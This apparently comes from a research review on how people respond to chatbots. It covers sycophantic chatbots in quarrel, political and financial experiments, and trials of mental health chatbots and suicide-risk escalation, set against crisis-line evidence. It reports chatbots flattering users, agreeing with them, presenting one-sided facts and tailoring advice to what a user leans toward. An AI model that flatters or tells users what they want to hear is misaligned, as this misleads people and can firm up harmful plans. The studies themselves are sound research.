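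People who talked to the agreeing chatbot were more certain of their views than those who talked to the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those who talked to the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, an agreeing chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral one did. Much of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from disapproval making people reconsider.

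If so, the harm depends heavily on what the person would have done without the chatbot. An agreeing chatbot may do little harm to someone who would otherwise have talked to nobody, but a lot to someone whose sister would have told them to apologise.

Agreement had one worrying effect even compared with the neutral chatbot. People reported stronger intentions to act on the agreeable chatbot's advice, which was also more self-focused and less considerate of others.

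The evidence that agreement hardens people's views is somewhat stronger for politics. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Brief conversations with agreeing chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, mainly because the chatbots presented one-sided facts. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable but did not drive the change in attitudes. A chatbot that stops flattering users but still selects facts that support their views could therefore be just as harmful.

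### Decisions with real money

Experiments that measure choices rather than feelings are more reassuring. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or sharing money with someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one.

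The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, it moved people away from that leaning, and the choices of people who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chatbot. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite. The more sycophantic version moderated people's choices less, but it did not push them significantly further towards their leaning than deciding alone did.

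This is probably because even a biased adviser mentions things the person had not considered. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate. That is encouraging for someone calmly choosing an investment, but a person with a grudge may not want to hear the other side and may tell the chatbot not to present it.

Maier and colleagues also found no statistically significant effect on a real choice. Their participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. On average, they gave the charity £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to another participant and £30.40 if they talked to nobody. People found the AI more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, so such ratings are again a poor guide to what people do.

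When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave everything to the charity in all 20 attempts. When it advised people in conversation and named an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. Maier and colleagues conclude that it adapted to the person it was talking to. A model's answer to a single question may therefore be a poor guide to the advice it gives someone who has already partly made up their mind.

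### Whether people follow the advice, and whether it helps

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the largest of the trials on following advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed personal problems said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions.

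Both percentages rely on participants' reports of their own behaviour and include some people who would have done the same without the chatbot, so neither measures how many people acted because of it. The control group's high figure suggests that people readily say they followed advice, whatever it was about.

The share of people who said they followed the advice hardly varied with the stakes. The researchers had language models rate each piece of advice by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was, and more than 60% of people reported following even the advice with the highest ratings. People were most likely to follow advice about moderately serious problems, but 62% did so even for problems they called very serious. People were not randomly assigned serious problems or high-stakes advice, so these comparisons may reflect differences between the people.

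The advice was also mostly sound. An automatic filter replaced potentially harmful replies before participants saw them, though only 22 people would have received such a reply without the filter. The trial therefore shows that people say they act on sensible advice when a lot is at stake, but not whether they would follow dangerous advice as readily.

People who discussed their problems were also no better off than those who talked about hobbies. Their well-being was slightly lower immediately after the conversation, and the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. By then, about 6–8% of participants in each group had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety. Giving the chatbot personal information about users made them slightly more likely to follow its advice (77.7% compared with 73.6%) and slightly improved their well-being at follow-up.

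Longer use does not seem to change this result. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025), people talked to chatbots for a month. Chatbots that behaved as though they wanted a relationship with the user had no discernible effect on emotional or social health.

### Risky plans

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned a chatbot to support or oppose a dangerous plan, such as stopping a necessary medicine, confronting someone who might turn violent or gambling away savings. There also seems to be no such experiment on quitting a job, a less clear case because it may be the right decision. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest by studying doubtful habits and broken friendships.

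The closest evidence on medicines is a field experiment in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), which randomly offered patients access to a chatbot. The offer did not materially change whether they attended appointments, bought their medication or completed tests. However, only 17% of patients with access used the chatbot, so even a sizeable effect on those users would have been hard to detect in the whole group. The researchers also did not vary whether the chatbot agreed with patients who wanted to stop treatment.

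### How agreement could firm up a plan

Suppose the man with the grievance is still unsure about his plan for Saturday. He tells the chatbot his side of the story, and it agrees that his brother deserves to suffer. He could then become more committed to the plan in six steps, some of which researchers have tested on milder problems.

1. **He becomes surer that he is right.** This is the best-tested step. People end up more certain after agreement than after disapproval, but the evidence is mixed on whether agreement makes them more certain than a neutral reply would.
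2. **He thinks less about his brother's side.** The agreeing replies in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues mentioned the other person less often. Whether readers then think less about that person is doubtful, given what Ibrahim and colleagues found about perspective-taking.
3. **He stops looking for a second opinion.** In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal situation with an agreeing or neutral chatbot. Those who met with agreement felt more strongly that they had talked about it enough (d = 0.26), and expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand (d = 0.18). These are small effects, and in the three-week trial agreement did not reduce the time people spent with others.
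4. **He moves from wondering to intending.** Agreement made people less willing to apologise and more inclined to follow the chatbot's advice. Nobody has tested whether it strengthens an intention to hurt someone.
5. **He returns and hears the same thing again.** Participants usually wanted to go back to agreeing chatbots, but repetition did not make them more certain over three weeks. That may be because the chatbot forgot each conversation and people did not keep returning to a single plan.
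6. **He goes to his brother's house.** The trials have measured only small acts, such as donating money or following everyday advice, and those that measured real choices found no sign that ordinary chatbots pushed people further the way they were leaning.

The fifth step deserves more study because people in crisis may discuss the same plan for days. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Repeated use did more than personalisation to change how close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it. In a two-day pilot, the researchers noticed that the model sometimes made conversations more emotionally intense, so before the main study they instructed it not to. The trial therefore cannot show how such escalation affects people. It also did not include versions of the chatbot designed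 to agree more or less than the others.

### Whether pushback backfires

If agreement is risky, a chatbot that argues back may not solve the problem. Some people hold to their position more firmly when they feel someone is trying to control them, which psychologists call reactance. Others may leave for a chatbot that agrees with them, and the first chatbot then loses its chance to suggest help.

In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) tested how people react to different kinds of pushback. They asked 158 people to imagine that they intended to do something inadvisable, such as eating fast food despite high blood pressure or buying a television they shouldn't buy. A chatbot then objected bluntly, politely or with a pretended slip of the tongue. Participants described how the reply had affected their intention, and the researchers classified their answers.

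| Style | No effect on intention | Would change their plan |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 52% | 11% |
| Pretended slip | 40% | 22% |
| Polite | 27% | 33% |

Blunt replies also made people angrier and felt more like a threat to their freedom. One participant admitted that the chatbot was right but said it "Made me want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm". Polite replies bored some people, and a few wanted the chatbot to be firmer.

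These results count more against giving orders than against disagreeing. The blunt chatbot told people what they should and should not do, usually without giving a reason, whereas the successful conversations about conspiracy theories relied on evidence. The plans were also imaginary and the stakes low. Cox and colleagues did not include a chatbot that agreed, so the results don't show whether blunt pushback was worse than approval.

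Experiments that compare agreeing and disagreeing chatbots find that pushback makes people less certain of their views on average. In the studies by Cheng and colleagues, a chatbot's disapproval made participants less sure they were right and more willing to apologise. Rathje and colleagues found that disagreeing chatbots made political attitudes less extreme and less certain. As with conspiracy beliefs, though, these averages could hide a few people who moved the other way.

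There is better evidence for the risk that disagreeing chatbots drive people away. Participants saw the disagreeing political chatbots as highly biased and the agreeing ones as unbiased, and preferred to talk to the agreeing ones. People also rated chatbots that promoted conspiracy theories favourably, which fits this pattern. In the quarrel experiments, people rated agreeing replies about 9–15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return to the chatbot. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeing chatbot. They chose it because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them, not because they thought its advice was more useful.

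However, users do not always want more agreement. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The ordinary one was already sycophantic, so people may like some agreement but not too much. Participants were also solving set tasks, which flattery hinders, rather than asking for sympathy.

A chatbot can only dissuade people who keep listening. Suppose blunt pushback makes 30% of people leave at once and dissuades 20% of those who stay, while gentler pushback makes 5% leave and dissuades 15% of those who stay. Both would dissuade about 14 people in every 100, but the gentler version would leave 95 people, rather than 70, still talking to a chatbot that could refer them to someone else. Nobody has measured these rates for people with harmful plans, and asking people whether they would return is a weak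 substitute for recording who leaves.

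## Clinical trials of mental health chatbots

Clinical trials usually recruit people who are already distressed, whereas the experiments on personal advice mostly recruited members of the public with everyday problems. The trials give some participants a chatbot and compare their symptoms a few weeks later with those of the rest. Some participants have suicidal thoughts, so a trial could in principle show whether a chatbot makes a suicide attempt less likely.

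No randomised trial of a generative chatbot published by late 2026 appears to have used suicidal thoughts or attempts as its main outcome. Most trials measured depression and anxiety in people screened for acute risk. The evidence about suicide comes from exclusion rules, safety records and a few studies without a comparison group.

### Scripted apps, purpose-built chatbots and general assistants

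A scripted therapy app chooses its replies from text that people wrote in advance. Woebot, one of the best known, leads users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and question thoughts that make them feel worse. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) tested Woebot in a two-week trial with 70 students. Depression fell more among Woebot users than among students who got a self-help e-book, with an effect size of 0.44.

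Purpose-built generative chatbots write new replies using a language model that their developers have trained or instructed to give psychological support. Therabot, from Dartmouth College in the United States, is an example. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude also generate their replies, but MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* points out that their makers built them to do everything from writing code to planning holidays.

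A scripted app's writers can check every reply before release, so the app is unlikely to help anyone plan a harmful act, though it may answer a disclosure with something irrelevant. Nobody can check a generative chatbot's replies in advance. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) quotes Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the Therabot trial, as saying that "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back".

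Much of the favourable evidence concerns older chatbots, which select stored replies. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 1,301 participants. The chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations and had almost no effect on anxiety (0.03). Eight of the trials tested chatbots that select stored replies, and two tested chatbots that generate their own. The researchers repeated their search in August 2026 and found no more eligible trials, but they had excluded pilot studies and chatbots that did not use CBT.

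### What the main trials found

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waitlist. Therabot prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. Symptoms of all three conditions fell significantly more in the Therabot group than in the waitlist group. Dartmouth reports that Therabot users' scores fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety, and 19% for concerns about weight and body image. These percentages compare users with their own earlier scores, so they include any improvement that would have happened on the waitlist.

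*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a purpose-built chatbot with a general assistant. One group used ChatMind, a generative therapy app that helps people find small steps towards a solution. A second group talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and a third received no intervention. Both chatbots reduced scores on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire with a maximum score of 27. Neither significantly affected anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression scale. The comparison between ChatGPT and no intervention was exploratory and was not corrected for the number of tests.

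In the largest of these trials, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 995 distressed students in Israel to a chatbot called Kai, weekly group therapy with a psychologist, or a waitlist (*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, April 2026). Kai reduced anxiety by about two points more than either alternative, on a scale from 0 to 21, and reduced depression more than the waitlist did. It made no difference to post-traumatic stress.

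Woebot's makers compared a generative version of their app with the scripted one. The study, *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025), measured satisfaction, engagement and safety rather than symptoms. Users were about equally satisfied with the two versions, but the generative one correctly restated their problem 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the scripted one.

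| Trial | People | Comparison | Length | Effect on depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz and colleagues | 210 | Waitlist | 8 weeks | 51% fall among users, significantly more than on the waitlist |
| Kuta and colleagues | 147 | ChatGPT; no intervention | 3 weeks | Compared with nothing: d = −0.47 (ChatMind), −0.44 (ChatGPT) |
| Shoshani and colleagues | 995 | Group therapy; waitlist | 12 weeks | 2.0 points lower than waitlist |
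| Campellone and colleagues | 160 | Scripted version | 2 weeks | Not an outcome |

Some of the researchers had a stake in the results. Everyone who wrote up the Woebot trial worked for Woebot Health, and Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, which makes Kai, according to Dolan's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (2026).

### Why a waitlist flatters a treatment

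Many people with depression get better within weeks whatever they do, and people tend to join trials when they feel especially bad. Comparing the chatbot group with a randomly assigned waitlist removes both effects, because people on the waitlist improve for the same reasons.

In a trial that compares a chatbot with a waitlist, people with the chatbot get more than therapy. They also get attention, a daily routine and the belief that something is being done for them. People on the waitlist get none of this, may be disappointed, and may put off looking for other help because they expect the chatbot later. Both groups know which one they are in, and they rate their own symptoms. The measured difference between the groups includes all of these influences, so it cannot show whether the therapy in the chatbot had any effect.

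The ChatMind trial shows how much the choice of comparison group can matter. The therapy app had a moderate effect compared with no intervention, but its effect was almost zero compared with ChatGPT without special instructions (d = 0.03). Perhaps both chatbots are good at therapy, or perhaps people feel better after any regular, sympathetic conversation about their problems. The trial was too small to rule out a modest difference between the chatbots, because Kuta and colleagues had planned it to detect only very large effects.

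In other trials, too, larger effects tend to appear when the comparison is weaker. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* lists an effect on depression of 0.44 for Woebot against an e-book and 0.98 for another chatbot against a waitlist. The chatbots also differed, which may explain part of the gap. The British trial of personal advice, whose control group also talked to a chatbot, found no lasting benefit.

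Comparing a chatbot with treatment delivered by people is not always a strict test. In the Israeli trial, group therapy reduced anxiety no more than waiting did, so the students who used Kai improved more than students in a treatment that did not seem to be working. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, object that earlier reviews often combined trials with different kinds of comparison groups. It is unclear what alternative an average across such trials compares chatbots with.

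### Who was missing from the trials

Jaroszewski, Arcese and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusion of Participants with Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*, reviewed 212 randomised trials of digital CBT programmes from 2005 to 2024. About 77% excluded people because of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and this share hardly changed over the period. More than half of the trials with such a rule did not report how many people it excluded, and 61% did not report both the questionnaire and the cut-off score.

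Chatbot trials have also tended to exclude people at high risk. Woebot's researchers turned away anyone who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the past year. The Therabot trial excluded people with bipolar disorder or active psychosis and people in treatment for active suicidality, according to its registration (Veeva, *Chatbot for Depression Anxiety and Eating Disorders*). The ChatMind trial excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment. The students who used Kai had mild to moderate distress.

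Researchers had good reasons for these rules, since they did not know whether the chatbots were safe, but the rules exclude the people for whom a chatbot's reply might matter most. The trials also provide almost no evidence about delusions because they excluded people with psychosis, and none of the four reported violence towards others as an outcome.

Participants can report suicidal thoughts during a trial even if it excluded people who recently had them. *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior* followed 80 people using a CBT app for body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. The app's trial had excluded people with active suicidal thoughts in the past month, but when asked weekly over the next three months, 42.5% reported suicidal thoughts at least once.

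In the Woebot trial, software checked each message for a clear intention to harm oneself or others, or a mention of having recently done so. It flagged at least one message from 20 of the 81 people using the generative version and from 13 of the 78 using the scripted one. Some of these flags may have been false alarms.

Campellone and colleagues reviewed all 2,207 texts that the generative version produced and found that none broke the safety rules, such as the ban on medical advice. However, the app never passed flagged messages to the language model and instead offered the user a list of helplines. The result supports the filter but does not show how the model would respond to a suicidal user, because the model did not have to answer the most dangerous messages.

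### Monitoring is not the same as measuring

If a trial measures suicidal thoughts as an outcome, researchers ask all participants the same questions before and after and compare the groups. In a trial that only monitors suicidal thoughts for safety, staff respond when someone discloses a crisis or software detects one. Monitoring can protect participants, but it misses people who get worse or better without telling anyone.

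The trials collected some data on suicidal thoughts. The ninth question of the PHQ-9 asks how often people have had thoughts that they would be better off dead or of hurting themselves. Kuta and colleagues used this questionnaire but analysed only the total score, so readers cannot tell whether suicidal thoughts changed.

An adverse event is any harm to a participant's health during a trial, whatever the cause. The Woebot trial had no serious adverse events, and the ChatMind trial reported none of any kind. These results are only weakly reassuring because the trials had so few users. If the generative Woebot caused a crisis in one user out of every 50, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of no crises among 81 users. Participants also used the chatbot for only two weeks, and nobody followed them up afterwards.

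### When people had to step in

Heinz and colleagues checked conversations in the Therabot trial and stood ready to contact participants. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate chatbot replies, such as medical advice, 13 times. The Therabot group had 106 people, so there was about one safety intervention for every seven users, although some people may have needed more than one. The researchers therefore tested Therabot together with a team of professionals, and no group used the chatbot without that team.

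*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, October 2026) examines this kind of human escalation, in which software alerts a person who then contacts the user. The study followed adults who used a wellness chatbot called Sona. In the first phase, 13% of 624 people reported at least some thoughts of death or self-harm on the PHQ-9. Clinicians first tried to phone them an average of about 11 minutes after the alert, but reached only 31%.

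For the second phase, the researchers recruited 650 people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. They also had a language model read each conversation after it ended and alert the clinicians to any sign of suicidal thoughts or imminent harm.

| Second phase | People |
|---|---|
| Completed the screening questionnaire | 650 |
| Triggered at least one alert within 30 days | 172 |
| Replied to a clinician | 73 |
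| Completed a suicide risk assessment | 53 |
| Were having suicidal thoughts at the time of the assessment | 1 |

That person triggered an alert on joining but did not answer calls, emails or texts. A month later they triggered another and replied by text that they were thinking of suicide and had made concrete plans. A clinician asked the county crisis service to check on them, and police visited. The person denied wanting to die, received information about local services and stayed at home. Nobody can say whether the visit prevented an attempt, but without the second alert no clinician would have known about the plan.

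In a separate test on conversations that experts had already labelled, the software flagged all 58 with active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged two of the 309 others. Clinicians, however, never spoke to 99 of the 172 people who triggered an alert. Of those 99, 55 kept using the chatbot and had 546 more conversations in total. Clinicians were on duty around the clock from Monday to Friday, but eight of the 50 alerts from conversations came at the weekend, when none were on duty.

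The researchers interviewed seven people who had triggered alerts, and several were surprised that a person had called but found it reassuring. Of those whom clinicians reached in the second phase, 60% already had mental health support, so the service often supplemented other care.

Glasner and colleagues tested whether the system could operate, not whether it reduced suicidal thoughts. Of the 133 people who reported such thoughts when they joined the second phase, 83 answered again after 30 days, and 45 of those (54%) no longer reported any. If the 50 who did not answer all still had suicidal thoughts, the share would be 34%. The study had no comparison group, and suicidal thoughts often come and go, so some of these people might have improved without the system.

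### Chatbots designed for suicidal people

A few teams have built chatbots for people with suicidal thoughts but have barely tested them on such people. *Development and evaluation of LLM-based suicide intervention chatbot* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes Mind Guardian, a chatbot that uses GPT-4 with instructions to follow a crisis procedure. It tries to calm the user, build trust, find the cause of the crisis, work out a plan and get the user to commit to not self-harming for the time being.

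Twenty psychology professionals played the part of a user and then rated the chatbot from 1 to 7. The average rating was 6.13 for helpful suggestions and 6.00 for overall satisfaction. Cui and colleagues conclude that the chatbot can provide effective treatment to large numbers of people with suicidal thoughts, but their study cannot support this because nobody in it was reported to be suicidal. Such ratings can show whether professionals find the replies sensible, which is worth knowing before a trial.

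*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026), a review of 11 studies, states the claim more strongly, describing Mind Guardian as having achieved "high efficacy across six outcome domains". One of those domains was how easy the website was to use. The only randomised trial in the review was a pilot in emergency departments, where a tool called Jaspr Health improved the delivery of recommended care. ReachMD, a medical news service, reports a similar kind of result for structured chat sessions with teenagers at risk. More of them completed and used a crisis plan than with the usual procedure, but the study did not focus on whether they attempted suicide.

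Researchers in Australia have run stricter trials of digital programmes other than chatbots. *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Self-Help Program for Suicidal Thinking* recruited adults who were having suicidal thoughts and gave the control group another online programme that took a similar amount of attention. The trial accepted people with suicidal thoughts of any severity, excluded those who had attempted suicide in the past month, and followed participants for a year. *Adherence and efficacy outcomes in young Australians with suicidal ideation* compared an app with a sham version among people aged 17 to 24 who had had suicidal thoughts in the past 30 days. Researchers could use these designs to test a chatbot, with clinicians on call.

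### From fewer symptoms to fewer suicidal acts

Depression and suicidal thoughts often go together, so a chatbot that reduces one might also reduce the other. The Sona data give some support for this. Each extra point on the PHQ-9, excluding its question about suicidal thoughts, was associated with 35% higher odds of reporting such thoughts, or 25% higher after adjusting for anxiety, quality of life and age.

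If this relationship were causal and the two-point reduction in the Kai trial fell entirely on those eight questions, the chatbot would lower the odds of suicidal thoughts by 36–45%, a very large benefit. But the Sona figures compare different people at one time, so they do not show what happens to a person's suicidal thoughts when a chatbot lowers their depression score. A person can improve by several points because they sleep, eat and concentrate better, while still thinking about suicide every day.

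Trial participants also differ from people in acute crisis. Lowering depression in mildly distressed students is weak evidence that a chatbot can help someone in a crisis, which may follow a break-up, an arrest or a night of drinking rather than weeks of worsening mood. Even when a chatbot changes someone's thoughts, it is uncertain whether their actions will change too.

As with conspiracy beliefs, an average improvement could hide a few people who got much worse. Trials would also need far more participants to detect a change in suicide attempts. So for now it is reasonable to think that chatbots relieve some depression for a few weeks, but not to estimate from this how many deaths they prevent.

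### A supervised product and an assistant used alone at night

Therabot's users sometimes turned to it more in the middle of the night, when people often feel worst and few therapists are available. They had been screened for the trial, and researchers checked their conversations with a chatbot that specialists had built for mental health support. Someone who opens ChatGPT at the same hour hasn't been screened and may be psychotic, drunk or planning a suicide attempt that night, with no research team to call them.

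The people who run the trials draw the same distinction. According to Dartmouth, Heinz said that no generative AI was ready to work fully on its own in mental health. According to a press release on EurekAlert!, Kai has a human support team on call at all hours. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that Kai's investigators see it mainly as an addition to other care or an early form of help. Even so, students who used Kai became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. That may be harmless if they no longer need it, but it could delay treatment for someone whose condition later gets worse.

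The ChatGPT group in the trial by Kuta and colleagues comes closest to ordinary use, because the researchers relied on the assistant's own safeguards. Its results are some evidence that a general assistant can help people with milder problems. But the participants were not in psychiatric treatment, and they had agreed to nine conversations over three weeks, with email reminders. They mostly talked to GPT-4o in late 2024 and early 2025. Someone in crisis may instead talk to a newer model for hours in one night about a single plan.

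## What crisis-line research shows about changing a person's mind

Chatbot trials have mostly excluded people who plan to kill themselves, but crisis lines exist to help them. Callers talk to a trained volunteer or employee, usually free of charge and at any hour. The main US service, the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, is a network of more than 200 local centres and was called the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline until July 2022. Researchers have tried for decades to find out whether talking to a counsellor stops people from killing themselves, and their results offer a human standard for judging chatbots.

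### Ratings at the start and end of a call

The simplest method is to ask callers how they feel at the start and end of the call. *Hotline Evaluation and Linkage Project Category II* (Kalafat, Gould and Munfakh, 2005) describes a study that did this at eight US centres in 2003 and 2004. Counsellors asked 1,085 suicidal callers about their intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain, and all three fell during the call. More than half of the callers had a suicide plan, and 8% had done something to harm or kill themselves just before calling.

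Interviewers reached 380 of these callers again, usually two to three weeks later. Hopelessness and pain had fallen further, but intent to die had not. Since the call, 43.2% had had suicidal thoughts, 7.4% had made plans and 2.9% had attempted suicide. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007) found that the best predictor of later suicidal thoughts and behaviour was the intent to die that callers still had when the call ended. So a change during the conversation is worth measuring, even though it often doesn't last.

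The study had no comparison group, and many callers might have felt somewhat better an hour later even without the call. Some may also have told the counsellor what they thought the counsellor wanted to hear.

### Listening in

*The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviews several studies that used silent monitoring, in which a trained observer listens to a call without taking part and rates both people. In one study, monitors rated 1,206 calls to centres in Quebec on a seven-point scale of urgency, from thinking about suicide without a plan to having decided to act within 24 hours. Urgency fell in 16% of calls, rose in 7.8% and did not change in 76%. Some callers started near the bottom of the scale, so their urgency could not fall much. Still, calls seem to relieve distress more often than they change how close someone is to acting.

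Monitors have also found counsellors doing the job badly. In 1,431 US crisis calls from 2003 and 2004, counsellors failed to ask about half of the callers whether they were thinking of suicide, and 15.6% of calls fell below minimum standards. In four calls, the counsellor told the caller to go ahead and kill themselves. In two others, the researchers had to start an emergency rescue because the counsellor had not. Practice may have improved since then, but a fair comparison would measure chatbots against actual counsellors, including bad ones.

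### What callers say afterwards

For *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal adults an average of 13 days after they called one of 12 centres. Nearly 98% said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves, a little or a lot. However, 40.8% had had suicidal thoughts since the call.

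The 88.1% figure probably overstates how many callers were dissuaded. A quarter of the callers (111 people) said they had been "not at all likely" to act on their thoughts, but only 44 answered that the question did not apply because they were not at risk of acting. More than 50 people therefore credited the call with stopping something they had also described as not at all likely. In the 2003–04 study, interviewers asked an open question about how the call had helped, and only 14% of suicidal callers mentioned that it had kept them from harming or killing themselves. That figure may be too low, because people do not mention everything when they answer an open question.

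Text and chat services are closer to chatbots, because people type to someone they cannot see or hear. Gould and colleagues summarise earlier surveys in which nearly 90% of people who texted the US Crisis Text Line found the conversation helpful, and nearly half of those who were suicidal said they felt less suicidal by the end. About half of suicidal users of the Lifeline's chat service said the same. Independent ratings are again less favourable. In a Dutch study reviewed by Hoffberg and colleagues, 189 of 526 chat records contained enough information to judge whether the person's ambivalence about suicide had changed. The ambivalence had improved in 18, worsened in 15 and stayed the same in 156.

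### A randomised trial of counsellor training

Researchers cannot ethically leave suicidal callers unanswered at random, but they can randomize which counsellors get extra training. Gould led a trial that randomized the order in which 17 Lifeline centres received Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST), a two-day course. Silent monitors rated 1,507 calls without knowing which counsellors had taken the course. The table gives Hoffberg and colleagues' figures for how much higher the odds of each change were when the counsellor had taken it.

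| Change in the caller during the call | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Less suicidal | 1.74 | 1.39–2.18 |
| Less overwhelmed | 1.46 | 1.18–1.82 |
| More hopeful | 1.35 | 1.04–1.77 |
| Less depressed | 1.31 | 1.01–1.71 |

If 50 out of 100 callers would have become less suicidal while talking to an untrained counsellor, an odds ratio of 1.74 means about 64 would have done so with a trained one. The trial is the best evidence from crisis lines that what someone says to a suicidal person makes a difference, because callers did not choose which kind of counsellor they got. But it had no comparison group of people who did not talk to a counsellor, and it did not measure what callers did after hanging up.

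In the trial, callers seemed to improve more with the trained counsellors, but monitors did not rate those counsellors as more effective overall. A study in which experts prefer a chatbot's replies to a counsellor's therefore cannot establish that callers would do better with the chatbot. Hoffberg and colleagues suggest that language software could support counsellors during chats and texts, but better-worded messages would not be enough to show that the software helps callers either.

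### Which techniques have evidence behind them

Counsellors combine several techniques in one call, so researchers can rarely say which of them helped.

| Technique | What the counsellor does | Evidence about outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Listens and helps the caller feel less alone | Callers who rated this highly were less likely to have suicidal thoughts later |
| Direct question | Asks plainly about suicide | Identifies people at risk; its separate effect is unclear |
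| Reasons for living and dying | Explores why the caller is torn | More common after ASIST training, but not tested separately |
| Safety plan | Agrees what the caller will do now or in a future crisis | Callers with a plan found the call more helpful but had suicidal thoughts about as often |
| Access to means | Helps the caller put distance between themselves and anything they might use | Little studied on crisis lines |
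| Follow-up | Contacts the caller again | Most callers say it helped |

Some of the evidence for asking callers directly about suicide comes from people whom nobody had identified as suicidal. In the 2003–04 study, interviewers followed up 801 people who had called about other crises. Of these, 52 said they had been having suicidal thoughts when they called, but only 27 remembered telling the counsellor. The centres had not assessed these callers' suicide risk (Joiner, 2007). A chatbot that waits for the user to mention suicide would miss some suicidal users.

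In the 2025 interviews, the counsellor's manner was more closely related to outcomes than anything else the researchers measured. For each step up a four-level scale of engagement, the odds of later suicidal thoughts were 24% lower. Better ratings for joint problem-solving and attention to safety were also associated with fewer such thoughts. But callers gave these ratings afterwards, and those who felt better may have remembered the counsellor more warmly.

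The evidence for follow-up calls also comes from callers' own judgements. In *Follow-up with callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline*, Gould, Lake and colleagues studied 550 callers whom counsellors from six centres had contacted again. Of those interviewed, 80% said these calls had stopped them from killing themselves. The Lifeline recommends follow-up calls, and its follow-up guidance for centres includes instructions for making a safety plan (National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, 2022).

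People without clinical training can learn some of these skills too. Gatekeeper training prepares teachers, colleagues and others to recognise someone at risk and connect them with help. One widely used programme, Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR), teaches people to ask directly about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and refer them to it. Persuading someone often means finding out what is stopping them from accepting help, such as cost or fear of the police. In the scripted conversations by Nepal and colleagues, chatbots asked about such barriers in only 2% of the replies that urged outside help.

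### How many people follow a referral

Crisis lines also refer callers to longer-term care. Gould, Munfakh and colleagues (2012), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, interviewed 376 suicidal callers about two weeks after their calls. Among callers whom a counsellor had referred to a mental health service, 51.9% had since used one, but most of those who did were people who already had a therapist or other treatment.

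| Suicidal callers with a mental health referral | Share who followed through or used a service |
|---|---|
| Already in treatment, used any mental health service | 77.9% |
| Not in treatment, used any mental health service | 24.1% |
| Referred back to a current or earlier provider, followed the referral | 68.1% |
| Referred to a new provider, followed the referral | 14.3% |

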